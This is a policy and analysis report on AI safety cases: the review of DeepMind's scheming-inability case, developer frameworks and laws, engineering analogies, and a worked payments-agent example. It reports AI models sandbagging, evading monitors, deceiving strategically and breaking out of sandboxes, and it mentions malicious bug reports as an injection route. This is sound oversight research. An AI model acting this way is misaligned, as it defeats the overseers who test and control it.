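The awareness tests received a lower rating partly because they are so similar. In nine of the eleven, the model has to work out that it needs to change a settings file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count only about three distinct tests. A model could fail most of the eleven for a single reason, such as giving up too early, even if it had considerable situational awareness.

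The stealth tests are more varied but don't always measure stealth. A model might fail "Strategic Rule Breaking" because it plans badly, or succeed in the decision test because it is persuasive. Phuong and colleagues themselves warned that their human comparison results were few and noisy and should be taken "with a pinch of salt".

A model could also score low because it deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this, but the reviewers found no technique for ruling it out and no estimate of how much it might matter. Sandbagging is especially a problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some of that awareness to sandbag. Evaluators who take low awareness scores at face value are therefore assuming that the model isn't aware enough to fake them.

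The reviewers object to the "absence of a proof" that the model wasn't sandbagging. No evaluator could have supplied one, given how often the evaluators in Taylor and colleagues' contest were wrong even after training the models. The reviewers could more reasonably ask Google DeepMind to train the model on successful demonstrations of the tests and report whether its scores jumped.

The reviewers also argue that systems able to cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that testing a system from the outside can't establish this. The arithmetic supports them. Google DeepMind later gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at these tests, and even 50 failures in a row would leave a success rate of up to 5.8% plausible. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion failures in a row. The one-in-a-billion standard is far stricter than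 the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention, and few AI developers could meet it by any method. But without other evidence, tests on this scale can't come close to establishing even 0.1%.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Premise 2 rests on the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Phuong and colleagues labelled their evidence for this as threat modelling and examples. Barrett and colleagues found little evidence beyond the analogy with employees, and they offer two counterexamples, both accidents.

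On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, staff had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

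Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's update meets the threshold and contradicts the claim about people as Phuong and colleagues worded it.

The update less clearly refutes premise 2. A defender could reply that a saboteur, unlike someone who makes a mistake, has to make a harmful change look innocent. But CrowdStrike's checks let a very harmful change through without anyone disguising it. A saboteur could have submitted the same update and, if someone had caught it, called it a mistake.

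The saboteur would still need to know which mistakes the checks would miss, or to try many times. An AI agent that writes a lot of code may get many tries. If reviewers miss one such change in a thousand, an agent that submits a thousand has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the misses are independent and the changes they catch make nobody suspicious. The example therefore weakens premise 2 most for agents that make many changes with little scrutiny, a case Phuong and colleagues already worried about.

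The comparison also depends on what "internal deployment" means. CrowdStrike could do so much damage because its updates went directly to millions of customers' computers. A model that helps maintain Chrome or Android might have similar reach, but one confined to a small research project would not.

The reviewers only briefly mention a third case, at the French bank Société Générale, but it may be the best test of the three because it involved deliberate concealment. In 2008, the bank lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid unauthorised trades. Premise 2 becomes true by definition if a defender counts anyone who gets past the oversight, including this trader, as having top human-level stealth. Evaluators then can't set the threshold for a test without first measuring how good the oversight is.

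Some of the reviewers' other routes to harm involve no scheming. In one, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent could then take passwords and set itself up outside the company. The reviewers thought this moderately plausible. The 2026 breakouts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents suggest the reviewers were right to take such routes seriously.

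### Was it meant to justify a release?

The reviewers judged the case by the standards they would apply to a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether Google had used it to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it played some part in the decision. But Google released the model in March 2025, before Phuong and colleagues published the case, and Fortune (2025) criticised the company in April because the model card was still missing. Google may have used the results internally before publishing them.

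Google DeepMind's rules suggest that the inability case was partly an experiment. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the capability levels for misalignment are exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and the company didn't tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

If the case was mainly research, it is unfair to expect the documents that an aircraft manufacturer would produce. Barrett and colleagues praise the thoughtful evaluations, the clear main claim and the decision to publish the tests for others to use. They say that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to Google DeepMind. The reviewers could find the weak premise about oversight because Phuong and colleagues had written it down. If a developer had published only the test scores, it would have been harder to criticise, but readers would have learned less.

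By November 2025, however, Google DeepMind was using the argument in a release assessment. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts judged that this was "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm" because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind was therefore using the inability claim to discount evidence of bad behaviour, although the misalignment levels still had no explicit acceptance criteria. The claim needs stronger support for this use than for a research experiment.

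### Later versions of the case

Phuong and colleagues limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. Some limit was necessary because developers are trying to improve the abilities the model is said to lack. An agent that understands its setting is more useful, and planning and understanding other people help with ordinary work as well as with stealth. The reviewers would have preferred limits that also depended on measurable changes in the model or its deployment.

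Google DeepMind has kept using the tests. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say the tests are meant to assess what a model can do without monitoring and whether it can evade monitors when a task requires difficult reasoning. The 2025 case combined these two questions under "oversight". The summary doesn't discuss the review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) does have a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

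Besides testing whether its models could scheme, the company has begun to collect evidence about whether they would. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act with more agency. These results can support a separate argument for safety if a model turns out to have the abilities needed to scheme, but they can't show that it lacks them.

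Ten days before the date on the review, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gave the stealth and awareness claim a more formal role. A model now reaches a "Tracked Capability Level" if it has enough of both abilities that, "absent additional mitigations", the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk and may add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable.

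The new definition still measures stealth against "basic oversight mechanisms". Under its wording, basic oversight counts towards the model's inability but extra safeguards don't. The company therefore has to keep basic oversight in place even for models below the level, because their low stealth scores are reassuring only while that oversight works.

This dependence on oversight may be growing. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including "Max Tokens". Its results on other awareness tests were inconsistent, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so the company judged the model still below the alert threshold. If a later model passes the rest of the awareness tests, the inability argument will depend entirely on that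 model's lack of stealth, and therefore on how closely people check its work.

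## What company frameworks and laws require developers to report

Google DeepMind measures a model's stealth with basic oversight in place but without extra safeguards. Other developers make different choices about which safeguards to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies that call for new mitigations when a model reaches a capability threshold. The company then has to decide whether those mitigations are good enough and how much to publish about them.

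### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each model two risk levels, from low to critical, in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Evaluators found the "pre-mitigation" level by testing the base model with tailored prompts, along with versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. They then found the "post-mitigation" level by running the same tests on the model with its safety measures in place.

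A high pre-mitigation level required tighter security, because a thief who copied the weights could get around the mitigations. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation level was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that level was high or lower.

OpenAI illustrated the scheme with an invented scorecard. The hypothetical model can buy extra server space when given a lot of scaffolding, but it fails once the mitigations are in place, and its autonomy level drops from medium to low. Someone who saw only the post-mitigation level couldn't distinguish this model from one that was too weak to buy server space even without the mitigations.

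The second round of tests was the weak point. A model trained to refuse may score zero on ordinary test questions whether jailbreaking it would take five minutes or a month. The framework also let OpenAI count restricting access to trusted parties as a mitigation, but testing a model can't measure how well a company vets its customers. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed" approach.

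OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the two scores with two internal reports. One of these, the Capabilities Report, gives test results for a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, run with the best available scaffolding. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning. The company treats even these results as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. A group of senior staff then decides whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold.

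The Safeguards Report covers the planned deployment. It lists how severe harm could occur, matches each route to safeguards, presents evidence of how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. A model at the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Under this scheme, a good filter can make a release acceptable but can't lower the model's capability level.

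OpenAI's old limit, "Medium or below," was crude, but outsiders could see what it was. The 2025 standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company chooses how to measure each safeguard's success. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, objects that the text gives no level of assurance and so isn't much of a commitment.

OpenAI's framework lists claims that could show a misaligned model to be safe, and the list includes both senses of "cannot". One claim is that the model isn't capable of carrying out tasks autonomously. Another is that it can't cause harm because it lacks the necessary output channels and permissions. OpenAI at least asks for different evidence for each claim, with tests of the model's autonomy for the first and attacks on the system's protections for the second.

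For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying the model. It commits to publishing information about safeguards only for models beyond the High threshold, and it may summarise or redact any of this. It doesn't promise to publish the two reports themselves.

OpenAI's framework also requires a new review if a change in deployment, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing an existing model's weights, means that the old reports no longer apply.

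### GPT-6 Astra crosses the Critical threshold

The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown rather than a stop. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued in environments that met new security requirements. The slowdown was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's own agents. Whether the slowdown met the 2025 framework's terms depends on when OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, which outsiders can't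 easily judge.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, and the company released GPT-6 Astra broadly two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This claim is about what the model could do if it had those tools and that access, and it would be more useful if it named them. The case for releasing the model rests on the safeguards around it and its behavior, including stronger resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of all external use in which the model has tools.

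OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. Deliberate underperformance makes the capability results less trustworthy, and evading monitors does the same for the safeguards. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions, but a control argument can't rely on how the model tends to behave.

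OpenAI has said that it will revise the framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

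Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version defined capability levels and the mitigations each would require. Much of version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers Risk Reports, including their contents, redactions and outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says the August 2026 report covers the risks by threat and by model, with the relevant capabilities, behaviour and mitigations and an overall level of risk.

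The overall level is therefore a judgement about models under their actual restrictions, although the report also discusses their capabilities. Such a judgement can account for details that a fixed threshold would miss, but it is harder to hold a company to because outsiders can't compare it with a limit set in advance. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice, but says the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

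Google DeepMind sets its thresholds on the model and decides separately whether the risk is acceptable. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition of critical capability levels as those at which models or systems may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures".

Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development. A model below that level may therefore be safe partly because of safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

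### The European code and the two state laws

Developers can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it define risk tiers by what a model can do, and can add other measures. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable given their mitigations. When eliciting a model's capabilities, evaluators have to match the effort that relevant misusers could make and take steps against sandbagging.

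California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations they apply, and how they review those thresholds and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't specify whether safeguards should be off during tests, so readers have to check each company's framework for these details.

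OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to meet both sets of rules, and it shows how hard it is to define every threshold the same way. The cyber and biology tiers describe what the model could do or help someone do. A model reaches the second of three loss-of-control tiers partly by being able to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. If OpenAI built a better monitor, the same weights might no longer meet that description. For manipulation, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

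The legal definition of harm is also much broader than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the legal definition, OpenAI includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A statement that a model poses no "severe" risk could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

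The European code requires developers to explain in a Model Report why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI has adopted this requirement. Of the reporting duties described here, this one comes closest to requiring developers to state what would make a claim about a model's abilities no longer valid.

OpenAI says it will update a report if something materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new integrations that increase risk, and a serious incident. The integrations example would cover a case like the payments agent's password, where access changes without any change to the weights. For its most capable models, the company will decide at least every six months whether an update is needed. It won't consider one necessary if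 the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. That exception is sound only if "capabilities" includes what newer elicitation methods could bring out of the same weights.

Internal use gets less attention. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public may never see them. OpenAI's framework applies to internal deployment "in some cases", to address risks from models that get around oversight.

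New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. According to GovAI, company frameworks were a foundation for all three sets of rules, which may be why the rules let companies set so many of the thresholds.

| Document | What the threshold applies to | What the release decision depends on | What the public sees |
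|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | The model with almost no refusals | Risk remaining under the safeguards | Evaluations and reasons for release, and safeguards for models beyond High |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Mostly the model, but partly its ability to evade monitors | Risk remaining under the safeguards | Details of the assessments in system cards or other launch reports |
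| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Reports cover capabilities and mitigations together | Overall risk under the mitigations | Risk Reports, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The model without additional mitigations | A separate judgement of acceptable risk | Safety reports on particular models |
| European code | Mainly the model's capabilities | Acceptable risk, given the mitigations | Summaries where necessary, while the full report goes to the EU's AI Office |
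| SB 53 | Capabilities, at levels the developer chooses | The developer's own review of risks and mitigations | The framework, and a summary of assessments at release |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began publishing risk reports in 2025 with a pilot, which argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes its conclusion that the models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions" that contribute to later catastrophes. The argument was about internal and external use of the models, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a stolen copy running unmonitored, although the quoted conclusion sounds like a claim about the weights when read out of context. Anthropic also extended the conclusion to future models within a stated scope, beyond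 which it needs a new argument.

Reviewers see more than the public does. METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report and an unredacted version of the later report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the later report generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Outside review is particularly useful for claims about safeguards, because a company may have good reason not to publish the details of its monitoring.

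METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) expected the public text to resemble the second in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised another review if any changes affected its opinions. This is sensible for most of a long report, but a small change in wording can alter a claim about ability. For example, deleting "under current monitoring" can turn a claim about what a model can do in a particular deployment into a claim about what it can do in general.

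METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from February 2026. One section argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, and the risk may still have been low.

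A claim that covers Opus 4.6 "or a less capable model" has to state whether it relies on the model's limited abilities or on close monitoring, or else set minimum restrictions for all the models it covers. If Opus 4.6 is safe because it can't do the research, a model that is worse at everything relevant should be safe too. But if it is safe because people watch it closely, the claim covers a weaker model only if people also watch that model closely enough, and a company could easily give an older model more freedom because it seems harmless.

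Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. The trust hadn't requested a review of it, according to thezvi, who thinks the trust should request one next time.

### Should the threshold apply to the model or to the deployed system?

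One argument for setting thresholds on the unrestricted model is that a company has to choose how to protect the weights and where to run the first tests before any deployment exists. At that stage there may be no customer-facing filter to assess, and the company's own staff may be using the model with few restrictions. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal work, so a threshold that applied only to the public product would have applied too late.

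Commercial pressure is another reason, because a company about to launch a model it has spent heavily on will be tempted to judge its own safeguards favorably. If it has already committed itself to a capability level, it has less room to justify a release. Because one set of weights can support many products, a measurement of the model also remains useful when the company adds a product or drops a filter, while a measurement of one deployment may not.

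The other side points out that an ability harms no one if no one can use it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, but offering one to the public carried different risks from offering the other to vetted defenders. Under a capability threshold, both get the same classification. Thresholds also become less informative as models improve. Once several models in a row have reached the highest level, that level no longer helps anyone decide which of them to release, and the decision has to depend on their safeguards.

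A threshold on the model can also miss danger that comes from access. The payments agent becomes much more dangerous when the manager gives it a password, even though its model is no more capable. If a threshold on the unrestricted model could block release by itself, it would also keep useful systems from people who could use them safely, including the defenders who use Mythos to find flaws in their own software.

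Both arguments are good, but they mostly support different decisions. The unrestricted model's abilities show how much protection is needed, and tests of the deployed system show whether the protection is good enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already make this distinction, though it matters much less for models whose weights are published.

People still disagree about whether some level of ability should rule out release however good the safeguards seem. OpenAI's Critical threshold looked a little like such a limit in 2025, when reaching it meant stopping development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. For Astra, the threshold served as a requirement for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model within four weeks of first determining that it might be Critical. Anyone who accepts that decision has to believe that the safeguards hold against a model that can sometimes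 evade OpenAI's monitors. Critics of the decision have to explain why no achievable safeguard would have been enough, or what evidence would have changed their minds.

Judging deployments by the harm they add also requires a baseline for comparison. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI has to announce it and remain more protective than the other developer. If dangerous help is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on one product prevent less harm. But several companies following the same rule could each lower their safeguards in response to the others, and each could correctly report that its own change had added little risk.

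## How to write an ability claim in a safety case

The European code requires AI developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Engineers of nuclear facilities, cars and railway signals have long had similar duties, and AI developers can borrow much of their practice.

### Nuclear facilities with and without their controls

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014) covers government-owned laboratories and plants that handle radioactive material but aren't reactors. It requires analysts to study each plausible accident twice. They first assume that the controls meant to prevent the accident or limit its effects are missing (the "unmitigated" analysis), then study the same accident with the controls in place (the "mitigated" analysis).

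The calculation for a release of radioactive dust shows the difference:

*release = material present × fraction damaged × fraction that becomes airborne × fraction fine enough to inhale × fraction that escapes the building*

In the unmitigated analysis, the last factor is 1, as though the building had no filters. Suppose this gives a dose of 60 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for someone at the edge of the site. The department requires its highest class of safety control at 25 rem, so this facility needs one. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) gives the example of a 99.9% efficient filter, which would reduce the last factor to 0.001 and the dose to 0.06 rem. If analysts recorded only the 0.06 rem, a later manager couldn't tell whether the process was harmless or the filter was very good.

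Analysts also have to decide what counts as a control. The unmitigated analysis leaves out filters, fire suppression, operators who step in, and nearly all administrative rules. It can include walls and containers if the analysts show that these would survive the accident. Without such assumptions, the analysis would describe what the department calls a "parking lot scenario", in which the accident can affect all the radioactive material in the facility.

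The same test helps classify refusal training, which has been a hard case. Refusals are part of a model's weights, but a jailbreak is an attempt to defeat them. They therefore belong in the unmitigated analysis only if the developer can show that they would survive a jailbreak attempt, which few developers could do at present.

Anything the unmitigated analysis keeps is called an initial condition. Analysts have to write it down and decide whether it needs a control to keep it true. For example, they can assume a limit on radioactive material in a building if a formal control enforces that limit, but they can't keep the assumption if the facility later drops the control. The payments firm's "cannot" claim isn't tied to the password in this way, so nothing prompts anyone to reconsider it when the manager hands the password over.

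### Parts made for someone else's system

A company that sells a model doesn't know what its customers will connect it to. Suppliers of car parts have the same problem when they design a part before any carmaker has chosen it. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context", and its guidelines (ISO, 2018) give examples of a system, a hardware component and a software component developed this way. The supplier has to guess what the rest of the vehicle will be like and design the part to fit. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) uses the term "assumptions of use" for the conditions that the supplier expects the finished vehicle to meet. A carmaker that uses the part has to check that its vehicle meets those conditions.

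Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write these assumptions as contracts in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Each contract pairs an assumption about a part's surroundings with a guarantee about how the part will behave if the assumption is true. "Strong" contracts have to hold wherever anyone uses the part, and "weak" ones hold only in some systems. A guarantee about an algorithm's accuracy, for instance, might be weak because accuracy can depend on the machine's physical properties. The researchers tried the method on software that they reused in two construction machines to move a lifting arm to a preset position.

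A company that sells agent software could do the same. One of its strong assumptions might be that customers install security updates. A weak contract might apply only to customers who require approval for database commands, and guarantee that the software won't run such a command without approval. The payments firm could rely on this guarantee after checking that it had switched approvals on.

Railway signalling has a similar arrangement. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026*, the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling, distinguishes generic safety cases from those for a specific installation. A generic case places conditions, called safety-related application conditions, on whoever installs and operates the equipment. A generic case alone isn't enough to put equipment into service. Under a template from Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, only a safety case for the specific project can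 support acceptance.

An incident in Wales shows what can happen when these conditions are missing. Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* describes how four trains ran without temporary speed restrictions on the morning of 20 October 2017. A signalling computer had restarted the evening before and failed to load the restrictions, but a display showed them as loaded. One train approached a level crossing at 50 mph when the limit was 19 mph, though there was no accident.

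The supplier had adapted part of the system from a French project. That part had no generic safety case because the French customer hadn't required one, according to *Report 17/2019 Cambrian Coast line* (2019) by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator. The British approval relied on documents that omitted critical assumptions about how the part would operate and described a version that later changed. The French line ended up with memory that kept speed restrictions through a restart. The Welsh line instead depended on signallers checking the display, but the same software supplied data to both the display and the signalling computer, so when it failed, the signallers couldn't see that anything was wrong. RAIB thinks a rigorous generic safety case would probably have exposed the flaw.

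The payments firm could repeat this mistake if its engineer approves changes after reading a summary that the agent wrote. A single misunderstanding could lead the agent to produce a destructive change and describe it as harmless. A safety case that relies on human review should therefore specify what the reviewer sees.

### The parts of a claim

The claim "The agent cannot erase the customer database" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The table fills in the missing parts for the payments agent. The version numbers, dates and figures here and in the rest of the example are invented.

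| Part of the claim | Entry for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4 with agent software build 212 |
| Action | Deleting the production customer database, with nobody cancelling the deletion in time |
| Who is acting | The agent, doing ordinary maintenance jobs |
| Restrictions | No production password, an engineer's review of every change, and a 48-hour delay on deletions |
| Rate and period | About a 0.8% chance over 1,000 jobs in six months |
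| Evidence | Jobs on a replica, destructive changes planted in the review queue, and cancellation drills |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or earlier if an assumption fails |

The entry for the system should identify the exact versions, because the provider of a hosted model may replace it without the firm doing anything. The claim should also define the action, as the confusion over PocketOS's backups showed. A firm that counts a cancelled deletion as an erasure will get a much higher rate than one that doesn't.

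The agent might erase the database by accident, or because an outsider wrote a bug report containing instructions to erase it. An outsider can choose the wording and try again after a failure, so a rate measured during ordinary work would greatly understate this risk. The firm needs a separate set of claims for attacks, with a test in which people write malicious bug reports.

A simple convention for restrictions would help: *a claim must stay true if the firm removes every restriction that the claim doesn't mention.* Suppose the firm also has a filter that blocks deletion commands. It can leave the filter out of the claim if it ran its tests with the filter off. Someone who later removes the filter then doesn't need to reconsider the claim. The firm has to run the tests with all the unlisted restrictions off together, which also guards against removing two safeguards because each seemed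 unnecessary while the other was there.

The firm should replace "cannot" with a rate over a stated period, and its evidence should include the number of runs and the number of different tasks.

The last entry combines a date with a list of events. The list ends the claim if someone grants the password before that date. Without a date, the claim could stand for years while nobody noticed that reviewers had become careless. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

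### Three claims in place of one

Even a complete claim about present ability doesn't show what would happen if a restriction no longer applied. The safety case should pair it with a claim about counterfactual ability, which names one change and gives the result. A third claim, about dependence, compares the two results with the risk the firm accepts.

The third claim is necessary because a restriction can greatly change what an agent can do but barely affect safety, or the reverse. For example, if an agent can write a deletion command with its filter off but has no connection to any database, the filter adds little safety. Conversely, if reviewers catch nearly everything, a small drop in their attention may exceed the limit.

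To work out its three claims, the payments firm needs some figures:

- The agent did 3,000 ordinary jobs on a replica, and six of its changes would have erased the database. That is one in 500, or about two in the 1,000 jobs expected over six months.
- Over the previous six months, the firm planted 20 destructive changes in the review queue. Reviewers missed two, or 10%.
- In 50 drills, the engineer on call failed twice to cancel a scheduled deletion within 48 hours, or 4% of the time.
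- The firm accepts up to a 1% chance of losing the database in six months.

If the reviewers and the engineer on call fail independently, the expected number of erasures is 2 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.008. The chance of at least one is therefore about 0.8%. The firm can now replace "the agent cannot erase the customer database" with:

1. *Present ability.* From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the payments agent (model version 4, software build 212) has about a 0.8% chance of erasing the production customer database during 1,000 ordinary maintenance jobs. This assumes that it has no production password, that an engineer reads the full text of every change, and that the database delays every deletion by 48 hours.
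2. *Counterfactual ability.* If the firm gives the agent the production password and changes nothing else, the agent can send deletion commands without review. Its chance of erasing the database over the same period rises to about 7.7%. When testers gave it the password to a replica with no delay and told it to erase the database, it succeeded in 57 of 60 runs.
3. *Dependence.* The firm's limit is 1%. On its best estimates, the deployment meets that limit only while all three restrictions work. With no restrictions, the chance of losing the database would be about 86%.

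The second claim reports 57 successes, which show what the agent can do when someone asks it to erase a database, and an estimate, 7.7%, of what would happen during ordinary work. A manager deciding whether to grant the password needs the estimate, while a security team worried about malicious bug reports would start from the 57 successes.

Writing out the evidence also shows how thin it is. Two misses in 20 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with reviewers missing up to 28% of destructive changes. By the same method, the on-call engineer might fail up to 12% of the time, and the agent might produce about four destructive changes in 1,000 jobs. If all three rates were that bad, the chance of losing the database would be about 13%. It is unlikely that all three are, but the firm should say that it expects to meet its limit and has not demonstrated that it will.

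The drills are probably the easiest of the three tests to repeat. If the firm fixed whatever caused the two failures and then ran 300 drills without another failure, the pessimistic figure would drop from 13% to about 1.1%. Planting enough changes to have the same effect would flood the reviewers' queue and alert them to the test.

### A register of assumptions

The three claims depend on their assumptions, so the safety case needs to list those assumptions in a form people can check. Each entry should name an owner, a regular check and an event that would make the claim lapse.

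| Assumption | Owner | Check | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach a production password | Head of infrastructure | Nightly search of its machine, with a decoy password hidden there each month | The search finds a real password or misses the decoy, or someone grants access |
| An engineer reads the full text of every change | Head of engineering | Weekly comparison of changes with approvals, and 20 planted changes every six months | A change has no approval, or reviewers miss three of the 20 |
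| Every deletion waits 48 hours | Database administrator | Monthly deletion of a dummy database by each known route | A deletion takes effect early, or someone adds an untested route |
| The engineer on call can cancel a deletion in time | Operations manager | Two drills a week | Three of the last 50 drills fail |
| The model and software are the tested versions | The agent's product manager | Automatic comparison before each job | Either version changes |
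| The agent does about 1,000 jobs in six months | The agent's product manager | Monthly count | The total passes 1,250 |

The firm can calculate several of these limits in advance. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of losing the database reaches 1% when reviewers miss about one destructive change in eight. Two misses in 20 are below that rate and three are above it. The limits of three failed drills and 1,250 jobs come from the same calculation. Three misses might be bad luck, but they are a good reason to stop and investigate.

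An owner needs the authority to keep the assumption true, and should hear about any plan to change it. The manager who wants urgent fixes at night would be a poor owner for the password entry, because he would be judging his own request. A check should also be able to fail. A nightly search that never finds anything may have stopped working, which is why there is a decoy. The decoy also lets the firm see whether the agent tries to log in with passwords it finds.

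A lapsed claim must trigger a response. At the payments firm, the deployment software could stop accepting the agent's changes until the owner restores the assumption or someone recalculates the risk. Only the claims that rely on the failed assumption lapse. If the 48-hour delay stops working, for example, a claim that the agent can't read customers' card numbers isn't affected.

People should also check the register before they change anything. The U.S. Department of Energy likewise expects staff at nuclear facilities to review the safety implications of a proposed change, even when it involves a control too minor for a formal safety rating. The payments firm could build the register check into its access system, so that a request to give the agent a production password automatically goes to the owner of that register entry, along with the second claim.

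### A password, a new model and a missing reviewer

The table shows how the firm's estimate would change in several situations. The figures for the new model come from an imagined second round of tests.

| Situation | Destructive changes in six months | Reviewers miss | Nobody cancels in time | Chance of losing the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 2 | 10% | 4% | 0.8% |
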